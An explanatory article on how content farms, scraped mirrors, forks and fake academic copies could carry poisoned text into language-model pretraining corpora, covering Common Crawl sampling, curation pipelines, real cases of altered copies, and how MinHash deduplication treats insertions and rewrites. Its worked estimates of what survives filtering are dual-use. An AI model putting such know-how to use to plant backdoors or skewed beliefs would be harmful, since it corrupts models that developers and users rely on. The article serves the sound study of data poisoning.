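# Content farms and scraped mirror sites as a route for poisoning language model training data

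## What are content farms and mirror sites, and how do their pages become training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained mostly on text that automated programs have copied from the public web. Data poisoning means placing text in that training data to change how the model behaves. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try this without access to an AI company's computers.

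Content farms and mirror sites look like convenient ways to get poisoned text into training data. A content farm is a site that publishes large volumes of cheap text to win search traffic, advertising money or influence. A mirror re-hosts text from another site, with or without permission. The owner of a mirror can add a sentence to a reliable article or swap a name while keeping the article's style and nearly all of its words. Neither a reader nor the software that selects training text can easily tell the altered copy from the original.

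### Farms, scrapers, mirrors and forks

The content farm took shape as a business in the late 2000s. Demand Media, the Californian company behind the how-to site eHow, chose topics with an algorithm that found the most popular search terms and matched them with the keywords advertisers were paying for, according to WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. The company worked out how much revenue each piece would bring before anyone produced it, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2009). Freelancers then wrote the pieces, often for a few dollars each, and Demand Media published thousands of articles and videos a day. Accuracy had little effect on income, because advertisers pay for visits whether or not the visitors learn anything.

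Scraper sites use software instead of freelancers. The software copies pages from other sites and republishes them, usually surrounded by advertisements. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, described the effect in *Trouble In the House of Google*, on the blog Coding Horror. During 2010, users complained that Google searches led them to copies of Stack Overflow's answers with advertisements added. Some copies ranked above the original, and in some searches the original did not appear at all, although Stack Overflow's terms required every copy to link back to it. Google supplied 88.2 percent of Stack Overflow's traffic that year, so the copies were competing for most of its audience.

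Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text with credit, so these scrapers were also hosting licensed copies. Licensed copies are common in the news business too. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, gives the same article in several online newspapers as a typical case of duplicate pages. The newspapers earn money from readers and advertisers as they would from their own stories. Other mirrors earn nothing and exist to keep an archive online if its main server fails.

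A fork starts as a full copy of a wiki, software project or other work. A new group then edits the copy independently, and the text drifts from the original with every change. The fork's founders may also want advertising money, but they are sure to gain editorial control and some of the trust that readers had in the original.

Google responded to the farms and scrapers in February 2011, when its *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change that lowered the rankings of sites that added little value or copied from others. The change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries and applied at first only in the United States. Google named no targets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) connected it with content farms such as eHow. That August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*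 (2011) announced that the change, by then called Panda, now covered more languages, and reported that it affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most of them.

Panda reduced the number of visitors to farms and scrapers, which lowered their income. It did not remove their pages from the web, and a program that collects training text doesn't need to use Google's rankings.

Language models later removed content farms' main remaining cost, which was paying writers. In 2023 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had a list of 150 sites whose news came mostly or entirely from AI, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by NewsGuard's Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put the count at 3,006 sites in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. NewsGuard counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI text without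 significant human oversight, looks like the work of human journalists, and doesn't clearly disclose the AI.

Many of these farms earn their money from programmatic advertising, in which brokers place advertisements automatically, regardless of the site's quality. Others exist to spread propaganda, as NewsGuard (2026) noted when it launched an automatic detector in March. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard's count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year is an average of only about 125 new sites a month, so either the farms have multiplied faster recently or NewsGuard has become better at finding them.

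### From web page to corpus

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text called the corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses selected examples and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant. Pages from content farms and mirror sites matter mainly for pretraining, which uses more text than any staff could read.

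Most public knowledge of that text concerns corpora that start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The non-profit that runs it dates from 2007 and releases its collection, now over 300 billion pages, in periodic snapshots. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, collected in two weeks. About 38 percent of the addresses were new to the archive, so a snapshot can include pages that did not exist a few months earlier. If all 3,006 of NewsGuard's farms were in the crawl, they would make up roughly one in 11,000 of those domains, though NewsGuard's list covers only sites that pose as news and that its staff have found.

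Common Crawl's crawler takes a sample of the web. Sebastian Nagel, who works on the project, explained in the mailing list thread *List of 1,000 websites* (2022) that it chooses addresses partly at random and partly by how central a site is in the web's network of links. More central sites may contribute more pages. The crawler also skips addresses with low scores and caps the number it takes from any one domain, according to another thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

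To rank sites, Common Crawl favours a measure called harmonic centrality. For a site *v* it is

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where *d(v,u)* is the number of links on the shortest path between *v* and another site *u*. A site scores well if it lies a short distance from a great many others. Common Crawl considers this harder to inflate with clusters of spam sites that link to one another than PageRank, the older measure, in which a site inherits importance from the sites that link to it.

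*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) divides the addresses a crawler collects into a core and a shell. The core consists of well-linked addresses that any reasonable crawling policy keeps picking up, while the shell changes from crawl to crawl and depends on the policy. A new scraper site with few links to it would presumably be in the shell, if the crawler found it at all.

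Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which pages crawlers should leave alone, and it avoids overloading servers. Common Crawl warns that, as a result, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. If a publisher blocks the crawler, but a scraper site that allows it has already copied the publisher's articles, the scraper's copies may be the only ones in the archive.

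Suppose a scraper site copies a guide to bicycle repair and adds a sentence recommending one brand of chain, and a crawler then collects the page. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the steps of the curation pipeline that turns raw pages into a corpus called Dolma 3.

Software first extracts the readable text and discards the page's code. This removes menus and most advertising, but a sentence inside the body of the guide normally stays. Rules then drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are very short or long, repeat themselves heavily, or contain common spam phrases. A classifier identifies the language, and the pipeline keeps only English. The pipeline then deduplicates the corpus by removing documents or passages that repeat others. It removes both exact copies and near-copies, which a method called MinHash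 finds by estimating how many short word sequences two documents share. This step could remove the repair guide as a near-copy of its original, or remove the original and leave the altered version.

Two more classifiers sort the surviving pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers. The developers use small test models to help decide how much of each topic to include, which for Dolma 3 raised the share of science and software. Within each topic, they drop low-scoring pages and may repeat the best ones up to seven times. Whether the bicycle guide is dropped or repeated therefore depends partly on how its score compares with those of other pages on its topic.

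Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering rules and language identification left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The final mix used 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of the original documents. That ratio is a poor guide to an English farm page's chance of being included, because many of the removed documents were in other languages or came from repeated crawls of the same sites.

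Other corpora follow the same outline with different settings. C4 is an early one that later developers kept using. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduces FineWeb, a corpus built at the company Hugging Face. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM, built as a testbed for comparing curation methods.

| Corpus | Common Crawl material | Size in tokens |
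|---|---|---|
| C4 | One snapshot from 2019 | 160 billion |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 15 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | All data from before 2023, a pool of 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 104 snapshots to the end of 2024, plus scientific papers, code and other sources | 5.93 trillion |

Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1 percent of the tokens in Dolma 3, even though it also includes other sources. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Wikipedia, the target of some earlier poisoning research, makes up 0.067 percent of the documents available to Dolma 3. An attacker who could reach ordinary web pages would have a far larger target.

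### Contamination, poisoning and retrieval

Poisoners may try to plant a backdoor or manipulate a model's beliefs. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or product in ordinary use, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues studied this by training small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then measuring which one the models preferred.

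The added sentence in the bicycle guide would be attempted belief manipulation if its author meant it to influence language models, but accidental contamination if the author only wanted to sell chains to cyclists. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found a large case of accidental contamination in C4, where the domain with the most tokens was patents.google.com. More than ten percent of the patents there came from offices that require a language other than English, so C4 contained machine translations of them. Others were scans of paper documents that software had converted to text. Although nobody meant these pages to mislead a model, they are still useful evidence about poisoning. The pipeline processes text without information about why it was written, so if unintended alterations pass through, deliberate ones of a similar form probably can too.

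Many chatbots also use retrieval, which is separate from training. They search the web when a user asks a question and compose the answer from the pages they fetch, without changing the model. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin that targeted key races for the US House of Representatives. According to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half of them. The network had 37 sites, one of which, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

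ChatGPT linked to the Beacon as its source, which suggests that it retrieved the page through search. A page retrieved this way influences answers only while the search system keeps selecting it, and Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. A claim learned in pretraining stays in the model after the page is gone, and removing it may require retraining. If a chatbot repeats a farm's story while searching the web, its answer is very weak evidence about what was in its training data, although a crawler may later collect the same page for the next corpus.

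### What a site owner controls

The owner of a farm or mirror chooses every word on its pages and can put the same words on as many sites as money allows. Other people make the decisions after that. Common Crawl or an AI developer chooses which pages to fetch, and the developer sets the filters and the mix. The chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished corpus is its inclusion probability, which Graf and colleagues break into factors:

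$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

Graf and colleagues studied comments that an attacker posts on other people's sites, so the first factor is the chance that a page accepts such comments. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled and estimated an overall inclusion probability of 0.13 percent. Site owners can post on their own pages without permission, which raises the first factor to 1. But the sample came from pages already in Common Crawl, and the owner of a new farm can't be sure the crawler will ever visit. The estimate could therefore be too low or too high for farms and mirrors.

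Outsiders cannot put values on these factors for the leading laboratories' models. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls, according to Penedo and colleagues, and developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold these details too. Li and colleagues observed that details of training sets were becoming rarer even for downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model in the Olmo series, said that the documentation was often too thin for anyone to reproduce the work. Nearly all the measurements of what gets through therefore come from open corpora. They do not show whether private crawlers visit many more farms than Common Crawl does, or whether their operators block farms more strictly.

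## What is changed or added when academic and technical text is copied?

Copies of academic and technical text often differ from their originals. A copy may surround an answer with advertisements, or it may be a whole paper reworded by a chatbot and credited to invented authors. The location of a change matters for training data because text extraction removes most advertising but keeps changes to the body of a page.

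The table sorts the known kinds of copy by what the copier alters. Its last column is an inference from how text extraction works.

| Kind of copy | What the copier alters | Usual motive | Is the change in the extracted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped answers | Advertisements, author names, dates | Advertising income | Advertisements seldom, names and dates sometimes |
| Reworded papers | Most sentences, often the authors | Selling publications | Yes |
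| Reworded preprints with planted citations | Wording, authors, reference list | Citation counts, apparently | Yes, if the pipeline keeps reference lists |
| Registered metadata | References that the paper does not contain | Citation counts | No |
| Hijacked journals | The journal's website, sometimes the papers | Publication fees | Yes |
| Cloned code | Malicious code | Infecting computers | Yes, in corpora that include code |
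| Edited encyclopedias | Names, claims, sources | Mostly politics | Yes |

### Scraped answers and reworded papers

The scrapers that Coding Horror described added advertisements to Stack Overflow's answers. Other scrapers also hid where the answers came from. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, told users it had seen copiers invent author names and posting dates, which makes the original harder to find. For anyone assembling a corpus, a false date is more troublesome than an advertisement because it can make the copy look older than its source.

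Academic copiers have a stronger reason to change the wording, because publishers run submissions through software that looks for matching text. Paper mills, which are companies that sell fake papers, evade this software by running a published paper through a paraphrasing tool, according to *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025). The tool replaces words with synonyms, even in technical terms, which have none. For example, "random forest", a standard method in machine learning, becomes "arbitrary timberland". *Tortured phrases* (2021) gave these expressions their name and estimated that the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accepted around 500 questionable articles.

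Tortured phrases are useful to investigators because hardly anyone would write them by accident. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022) describes a program that searches the literature for known examples, such as "fake neural organization" where the original had "artificial neural network". In 2022 the program used 276 phrases and had found 1,694 papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that by early 2025 it had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases each, and that publishers had retracted only 2,900 of them. People still have to check each result, partly because papers about tortured phrases contain them too.

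The psychologist Noah van Dongen found a text of this kind that named van Dongen in its copyright notice. It used the phrase "the replication emergency in mental science" instead of the usual "replication crisis in psychological science". *How I tried to get a paper that I own retracted* (van Dongen, 2023) describes repeated attempts to make the publisher, Prime Scholars, withdraw the text.

The market for such papers is large and fairly open. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 offers of papers for sale from over 200 social media channels and compared the titles with the published proceedings of IEEE, an engineering society. They found 1,720 matches across 286 conferences. At the most affected conference, these made up 23.51 percent of the papers. Some may not be copies, since paper mills can also sell newly written nonsense.

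Language models reword text far better than the older tools. Within a few months, Seongjin Hong, an environmental scientist and journal editor, handled more than 20 manuscripts that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Hong (2025), in *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, reports that the manuscripts' methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals. Yet the text-matching program iThenticate gave them similarity scores of only 2 to 5 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a genuine manuscript. Genuine papers share stock phrases with others in their field, so an unusually low score is a warning sign.

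The rewrites also had references with no apparent origin, some of them unrelated to the subject. Nearly all the manuscripts listed only one or two authors, with a well-known university and a private email address. Hong tried to verify the authors and found that they did not exist. The journal rejected these manuscripts at once, but each was a copy of a single paper, and Hong expects that editors would find it much harder to recognise one assembled from pieces of several. Deduplication software compares texts differently from iThenticate, so the low iThenticate scores do not show whether a curation pipeline would catch such a copy.

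### The fake preprint network

The editor stopped Hong's manuscripts before publication, but the same kind of rewrite has reached the public through preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review and without that kind of editor.

Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking Google Scholar for recent citations of O'Brien's work. One of the citing papers was a reworded version of a preprint that O'Brien had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, published in spring 2026 by Retraction Watch, a news site on research misconduct, follows what the three did next. According to the notes in The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, the preprint was a study of what users misunderstand about AI programming assistants. Liebel thought the copy read as if someone had asked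 ChatGPT to rephrase the paper and change nothing else.

The copy was on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. It named six authors, none of whom exists. Three had the real authors' affiliations, at Michigan, Reykjavik University and Heidelberg University. The theft made no sense to Baltes at first, since an invented person has no use for a publication. The reference list offered an explanation, as it contained many works unrelated to programming assistants and some researchers appeared in it repeatedly.

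The researcher who gained most worked at Inner Mongolia University in China. Liebel went through the 91 citations then recorded for one of this researcher's most cited works, a 2025 conference submission on designing catalysts. Four came from papers published by IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. The other 87 came from preprint servers, mainly arXiv, SSRN, Authorea and Cambridge's preprint server.

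Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on SSRN. Liebel quickly found the works they had plagiarised by searching Google Scholar for unusual terms that a language model would probably leave unchanged. Most of the first authors had an Outlook email address or a made-up institutional one.

Liebel opened every arXiv paper listed as citing the conference submission and found that none of them referred to it. An indexing error or false data about the papers could explain this, but nobody has established which it was.

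The researcher in Inner Mongolia denied any part in the scheme and suspects an impersonator. The researcher said they noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed the Google Scholar profile, and asked SSRN and Authorea to withdraw the papers. A postgraduate student at the University of Sydney, whose work the first fake paper also cited often, denied involvement too and asked SSRN to remove that paper. SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 papers for plagiarism before Retraction Watch sent questions, and it removed the other four afterwards. The uploader remains unknown. Liebel pointed out that someone could also use fake citations to discredit a colleague, so a person who gains from them is not necessarily guilty.

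Among the documented cases, this one comes closest to what a poisoner of training data would do. The uploader took reliable text, kept its argument and technical vocabulary, inserted references that served another purpose, and published the result on a respected site. A poisoner would insert a claim instead. The case also suggests that such a copy could easily go unnoticed, since a planted claim would leave neither of the clues that led to these discoveries. O'Brien found this copy because it still cited O'Brien, and Liebel found the others because they all cited the same conference submission.

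Fifteen papers would be a tiny addition to any corpus, but the trade is bigger on ResearchGate, a social network where researchers can upload papers without review. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, began with a paper that falsely listed one of them as a co-author, which led them to five suspicious accounts that had uploaded 2,988 papers. The papers dated before about 2022 look like genuine research that the account holders seem to have uploaded again to claim co-authorship. Most of the later ones look like language model output, often nonsense in a scientific format, with references that favour a few authors.

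Erdoğan and colleagues searched for papers with identical reference lists, which independent researchers almost never produce. They found 240 groups. One author received 224 of 436 citations from papers in these groups. The same search in a network of almost 35,000 particle physics papers found 309 groups, about a ninth as many per paper, and most of those were small. The comparison is rough because ResearchGate's pages load in stages and the team captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may be identical only in the part they collected. They think roughly 1,000 of the papers served to raise citation counts and the others to make the accounts look credible.

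### References that exist only in the metadata

A publisher can raise citation counts without changing a paper's text. When it publishes an article, it registers a permanent identifier, the DOI, with the agency Crossref, and usually sends the reference list too. Crossref passes on the list without correcting it, and other databases use it to count citations. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) showed that a publisher had registered references with Crossref that did not appear in its articles.

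They became suspicious of an article that had 107 citations and 62 downloads less than two months after publication. The papers that supposedly cited it did not mention it, and most of them came from three journals of one Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy. To measure the problem, Besançon and colleagues compared the number of references in each paper with the number in each database:

$$\delta_x^p = R_x^p - S^p$$

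Here *S* is the number of references that readers can see in paper *p*, and *R* is the number that database *x* holds for it. A positive difference means that the database has at least that many extra references. One paper had seven visible references but 47 at Crossref, a difference of 40. Dimensions, a citation-counting service, listed 13 for the same paper, a difference of only six, but all 13 were false and the seven real ones were missing. The difference is therefore a minimum count of false references. Across the three journals, that minimum was 5,978, about 9 percent of all registered references, and the false references mainly benefited two authors.

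A larger case came to light in July 2024, when a reader noticed an article with tortured phrases that had collected 237 citations in three months. In *Detection of metadata manipulations*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) traced the citations to false references in 2,782 Crossref records of the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. This time they compared the references themselves with the text of each paper. Two versions of the method gave totals of 80,205 and 80,909 false references, all citing the journal itself. One article received 6,059 of them, though Besançon and colleagues saw no reason to blame its authors.

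Training a model on the papers' text would not expose it to these references. The references planted in the fake SSRN papers are part of the documents, so a crawler that collected the papers could also collect the references.

### Cloned journals and cloned code

*Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations* (Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues, 2022) describes hijacked journals, in which criminals clone a real journal's title, ISSN (the number that identifies a periodical) and other details, then charge authors for publication and skip peer review. The first evidence of such clones dates from around 2011, according to *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025).

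The economist Anna Abalkina has kept a list of hijacked journals for Retraction Watch since May 2022. The list grew from a little over 100 entries at the start to more than 300 in late 2024, and passed 400 in December 2025. It includes sites that have since closed, so fewer are online at any one time.

Most hijackers used to choose small university journals, whose plain websites are easy to imitate. In 2024 a company that called itself Springer Global Publication, with no connection to the publisher Springer Nature, cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other large publishers. It copied their page designs, including the cookie pop-ups. One of its web addresses was that of ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform, with one letter added. The company registered DOIs under its own number instead of the publishers', which helped expose it. Its papers appeared to recycle text from other sources.

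In an interview with Retraction Watch, Abalkina cited a study that found plagiarism in 66 percent of a sample of papers from hijacked journals. Even when a paper is new, the site gives it a reputation that belongs to another journal. Abalkina estimated that a hijacked journal could earn over a million dollars within months if Scopus, a large database of academic literature, indexed its papers. Another study found 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus under the names of the real ones, and some of their papers reached a World Health Organization database on COVID-19. A web crawler would probably be no better at keeping these papers out, because the people who run crawlers have less reason than those who run academic databases to check which journal a paper belongs to.

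*DevPhish* (2024), a study of how attackers deceive software developers, describes attackers who automatically clone GitHub projects and add malicious code. They give each clone a name close to the original's so that developers will run it by mistake. Some attackers also buy stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that 90.42 percent of the projects with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from the site. About 30 percent of those still there in March 2025 were spam or active phishing malware. These figures cover every kind of promoted project, so they do not show how many were clones. A training corpus built before the projects disappeared could still contain their code.

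Other attackers use a project's reputation without copying any of the project itself. *SourceBroken* (2025) examined malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software, that named a well-known GitHub project as their source. Three of them named a beginners' template provided by PyPI's maintainers, which has more than 5,000 GitHub stars.

### Edited encyclopedias

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to fork the whole encyclopedia. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of the Russian edition, in June 2023. Its editors revise the copied articles to conform to Russian law.

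*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,925,452 articles from May to September 2023 on Russian Wikipedia and its fork, Ruwiki. The software on both sites numbers every saved version of an article, so the researchers could look for Ruwiki's latest version in Wikipedia's history. If it was missing, somebody at Ruwiki had edited the article.

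Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75 percent of the total. In a little over half of these they had changed the text, and in the rest only features such as tags, images or references. Another 0.92 percent of the articles were unavailable, and the remaining 97.33 percent were exact copies. The changed articles accounted for about 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles connected with both Ukraine and Russia.

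Trokhymovych and colleagues had a language model summarise each edit and then grouped the summaries. The largest group, 24.19 percent, described occupied Ukrainian territory as Russian, for example by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11.24 percent changed the wording about the war and removed words such as "invasion". A further 8.23 percent altered or deleted information about sanctions. Many of the other edits were routine maintenance. The shares are approximate, because a language model also named the groups and assigned edits to them. The study left out articles that Ruwiki had written from scratch, and it covers only the project's first months.

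Ruwiki's editors worked mostly during office hours, and their activity dropped sharply at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many may be paid, though the difference from Russian Wikipedia may arise because its editors live in more time zones.

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, uses a language model in place of editors. It began with 885,279 articles, about 12 percent as many as English Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's versions of those articles drew 69 percent of English Wikipedia's page views that month. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of the launch. They found a notice on 56 percent of the articles that the text was adapted from Wikipedia.

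Grokipedia does not share Wikipedia's revision history, so Triedman and Mantzarlis could not count edited articles as the Ruwiki study did. Instead, they cut every article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens, used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 is the highest similarity the method can register.

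| Grokipedia articles | Number | Mean similarity to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| With the notice | 496,058 | 0.90 |
| Without the notice | 385,139 | 0.77 |

Some articles without the notice were also copies. The one on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Other articles were rewritten more heavily, especially those on disputed subjects. Articles on topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial had a mean similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that changing a single word can alter the meaning of a passage while hardly affecting its similarity score.

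The sources changed as well. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of websites they consider unreliable and have blacklisted some of them. Among the Grokipedia articles without the notice, 11.7 percent cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9 percent of Wikipedia's versions. Using Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for the organisation's commercial arm. But Wikipedia also did better on independent ratings of websites, with well-rated sites supplying 27.4 percent of its citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

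Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok models, also cited 1,050 shared conversations between users and the Grok chatbot. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the answer appeared in the first section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article.

By 2026 Grokipedia had started to cite itself. A later extension of *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with their September 2026 versions. Article length and citation density had changed little overall, but the mix of sources had shifted. None of the 69 articles cited Grokipedia in November. In a larger sample of 1,000 articles from September, 29 cited it, a total of 269 times. Because the samples differ in size, these figures don't give a growth rate.

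### Motives

Most of these alterations were made for money, whether from advertisements, publication fees or malware. The fake references appear to serve academic careers, and Ruwiki's edits support a state's account of a war. None of the investigations described here found an academic mirror that had been altered to poison a language model.

Investigators looked for plagiarism, inflated citation counts and malicious software, not for poisoned training data. In each case the copier's gain helped to expose the copy. A poisoned mirror might bring its owner no visible gain, so this clue could be missing. In several cases nobody knows who did the copying, so the motive is also a guess. Hong wondered whether the rewritten manuscripts were an attempt to flood journals with misleading science or a developer's test of an AI program on editors, but could prove neither.

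Two political projects have a clearer connection with language models. Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian news, is aimed at crawlers more than at readers. Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to train language models on the edited encyclopedia. Openly training a model on slanted text does not poison other developers' models, but their crawlers may also collect Ruwiki's pages from the web.

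## What does deduplication do to an altered copy?

Deduplication may remove an altered copy or, as could happen with the bicycle guide, the original. Developers deduplicate for reasons unrelated to tampering. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, explains that unique data lets developers control how often the model sees each text, and that deduplication lowers the risk of the model memorising passages. Developers get both benefits whichever copy stays.

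Repeated text makes up most of a large crawl. *Olmo 3* reports that 67 percent of the web pages that passed Dolma 3's first filters were redundant exact copies. The AI company Reflection started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after removing identical texts, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Removing near-copies then cut the tokens in the English and technical pages by another 52.6 percent. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) also reported duplicates in every source it combined, most of all in Common Crawl and in code from GitHub.

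These figures do not show how common mirrors are, because they also include repeat crawls of the same pages.

### Identical texts, addresses and passages

Exact deduplication compares hashes, which are short numbers calculated from each document's text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an altered copy and its original both pass this step. If ten mirrors carry the same altered text, the pipeline keeps only one copy. But many mirrored copies have different hashes and are all kept, because the extracted text still includes each site's own header or footer.

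Deduplication by web address keeps one document per address. It removes repeat captures of a page but not mirrors, which have their own addresses. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), a paper on a corpus of mathematical web pages, describes using this method to cut 5.4 billion pages to 3.9 billion. The pipeline kept the newer capture of each address, so if somebody had taken over a site and changed its pages, it would have kept the changed version. Penedo and colleagues tried the method on FineWeb. It removed 71.5 percent of the tokens, and models trained on the rest did worse, so the team left it out.

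Other software looks for repeated passages inside documents. It may cut the copied text from an altered copy, because that text occurs elsewhere, and leave the new text that was inserted. A long article with one added paragraph could be reduced to that paragraph alone.

Dolma 3's pipeline has a rule that partly prevents this. The software looks for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. If such strings enclose a stretch of text on both sides and cover at least 80 percent of it, the software removes the whole stretch, including any short new pieces. A 60-word insertion in the middle of a long copied paper would disappear along with the text around it. It is less clear whether the original would survive, because the main text of *Olmo 3* states that at least one occurrence of each repeated string stays in the corpus, but the appendix describes the removal of all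 of them.

DCLM-Baseline's developers used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences already processed. *LSHBloom* (2024), a paper on faster deduplication, explains that the software splits each document into paragraphs and checks the sequences in each paragraph against the record. It can then remove repeated paragraphs or whole documents. A filter of this kind normally keeps the text it processes first, so whether the original or its copy is kept would depend on which is processed first.

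### How MinHash finds near-copies

To find near-copies, developers need a measure of how much two documents have in common. The usual one is Jaccard similarity:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of short word sequences in the two documents. The numerator is the number of sequences that occur in both, and the denominator is the number that occur in at least one. Identical documents have a similarity of 1, and documents with no sequences in common have a similarity of 0.

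Ten billion documents form about 50 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997, avoids most of that work. In FineWeb's version, the software lists every five-word sequence in a document, uses a hash function to turn each one into a number, and keeps only the lowest. Each distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to produce the lowest number, and the two documents have the same lowest number only if both contain that sequence. The probability of a match is therefore *s*, the fraction of the pair's distinct sequences that appear in both documents.

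The software repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 bands of 8 numbers. It treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. For *b* bands of *r* numbers, the probability of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

All the numbers in one band agree with probability *s* to the power *r*. The full formula gives the chance that this happens in at least one of the *b* bands. With 8 numbers in each of 14 bands, the probability rises steeply between similarities of about 0.6 and 0.85.

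| Similarity *s* | Probability of a match in FineWeb |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |
| 0.98 | Almost 100% |

Suppose a mirror copies a 3,000-word paper and inserts a 60-word paragraph in the middle. If no five-word sequence occurs twice, the original has 2,996 sequences and the copy has 3,056. The insertion breaks only the four sequences that ran across that point, so the two versions share 2,992. Altogether they contain 3,060 different sequences, which gives

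$$s = \frac{2992}{3060} \approx 0.98$$

FineWeb's settings would miss this pair about once in 100 billion times. Swapping a single word would change only five sequences and leave the similarity higher, at 0.997. In a shorter text, such as a 300-word news item, the same 60-word paragraph would lower the similarity to 0.81, and the pair would match about 94.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the copier leaves out the new paragraph and replaces every eighth word of the paper with a synonym. Each replacement breaks the five sequences that contain it, so only three in every eight survive. The two versions share 1,125 sequences out of 4,867:

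$$s = \frac{1125}{4867} \approx 0.23$$

This pair would match about one time in 9,000, although a reader would immediately recognise the paper. A thorough rewrite by a chatbot, like the manuscripts that Hong received, leaves even fewer sequences intact, so MinHash would almost certainly treat it as a new document.

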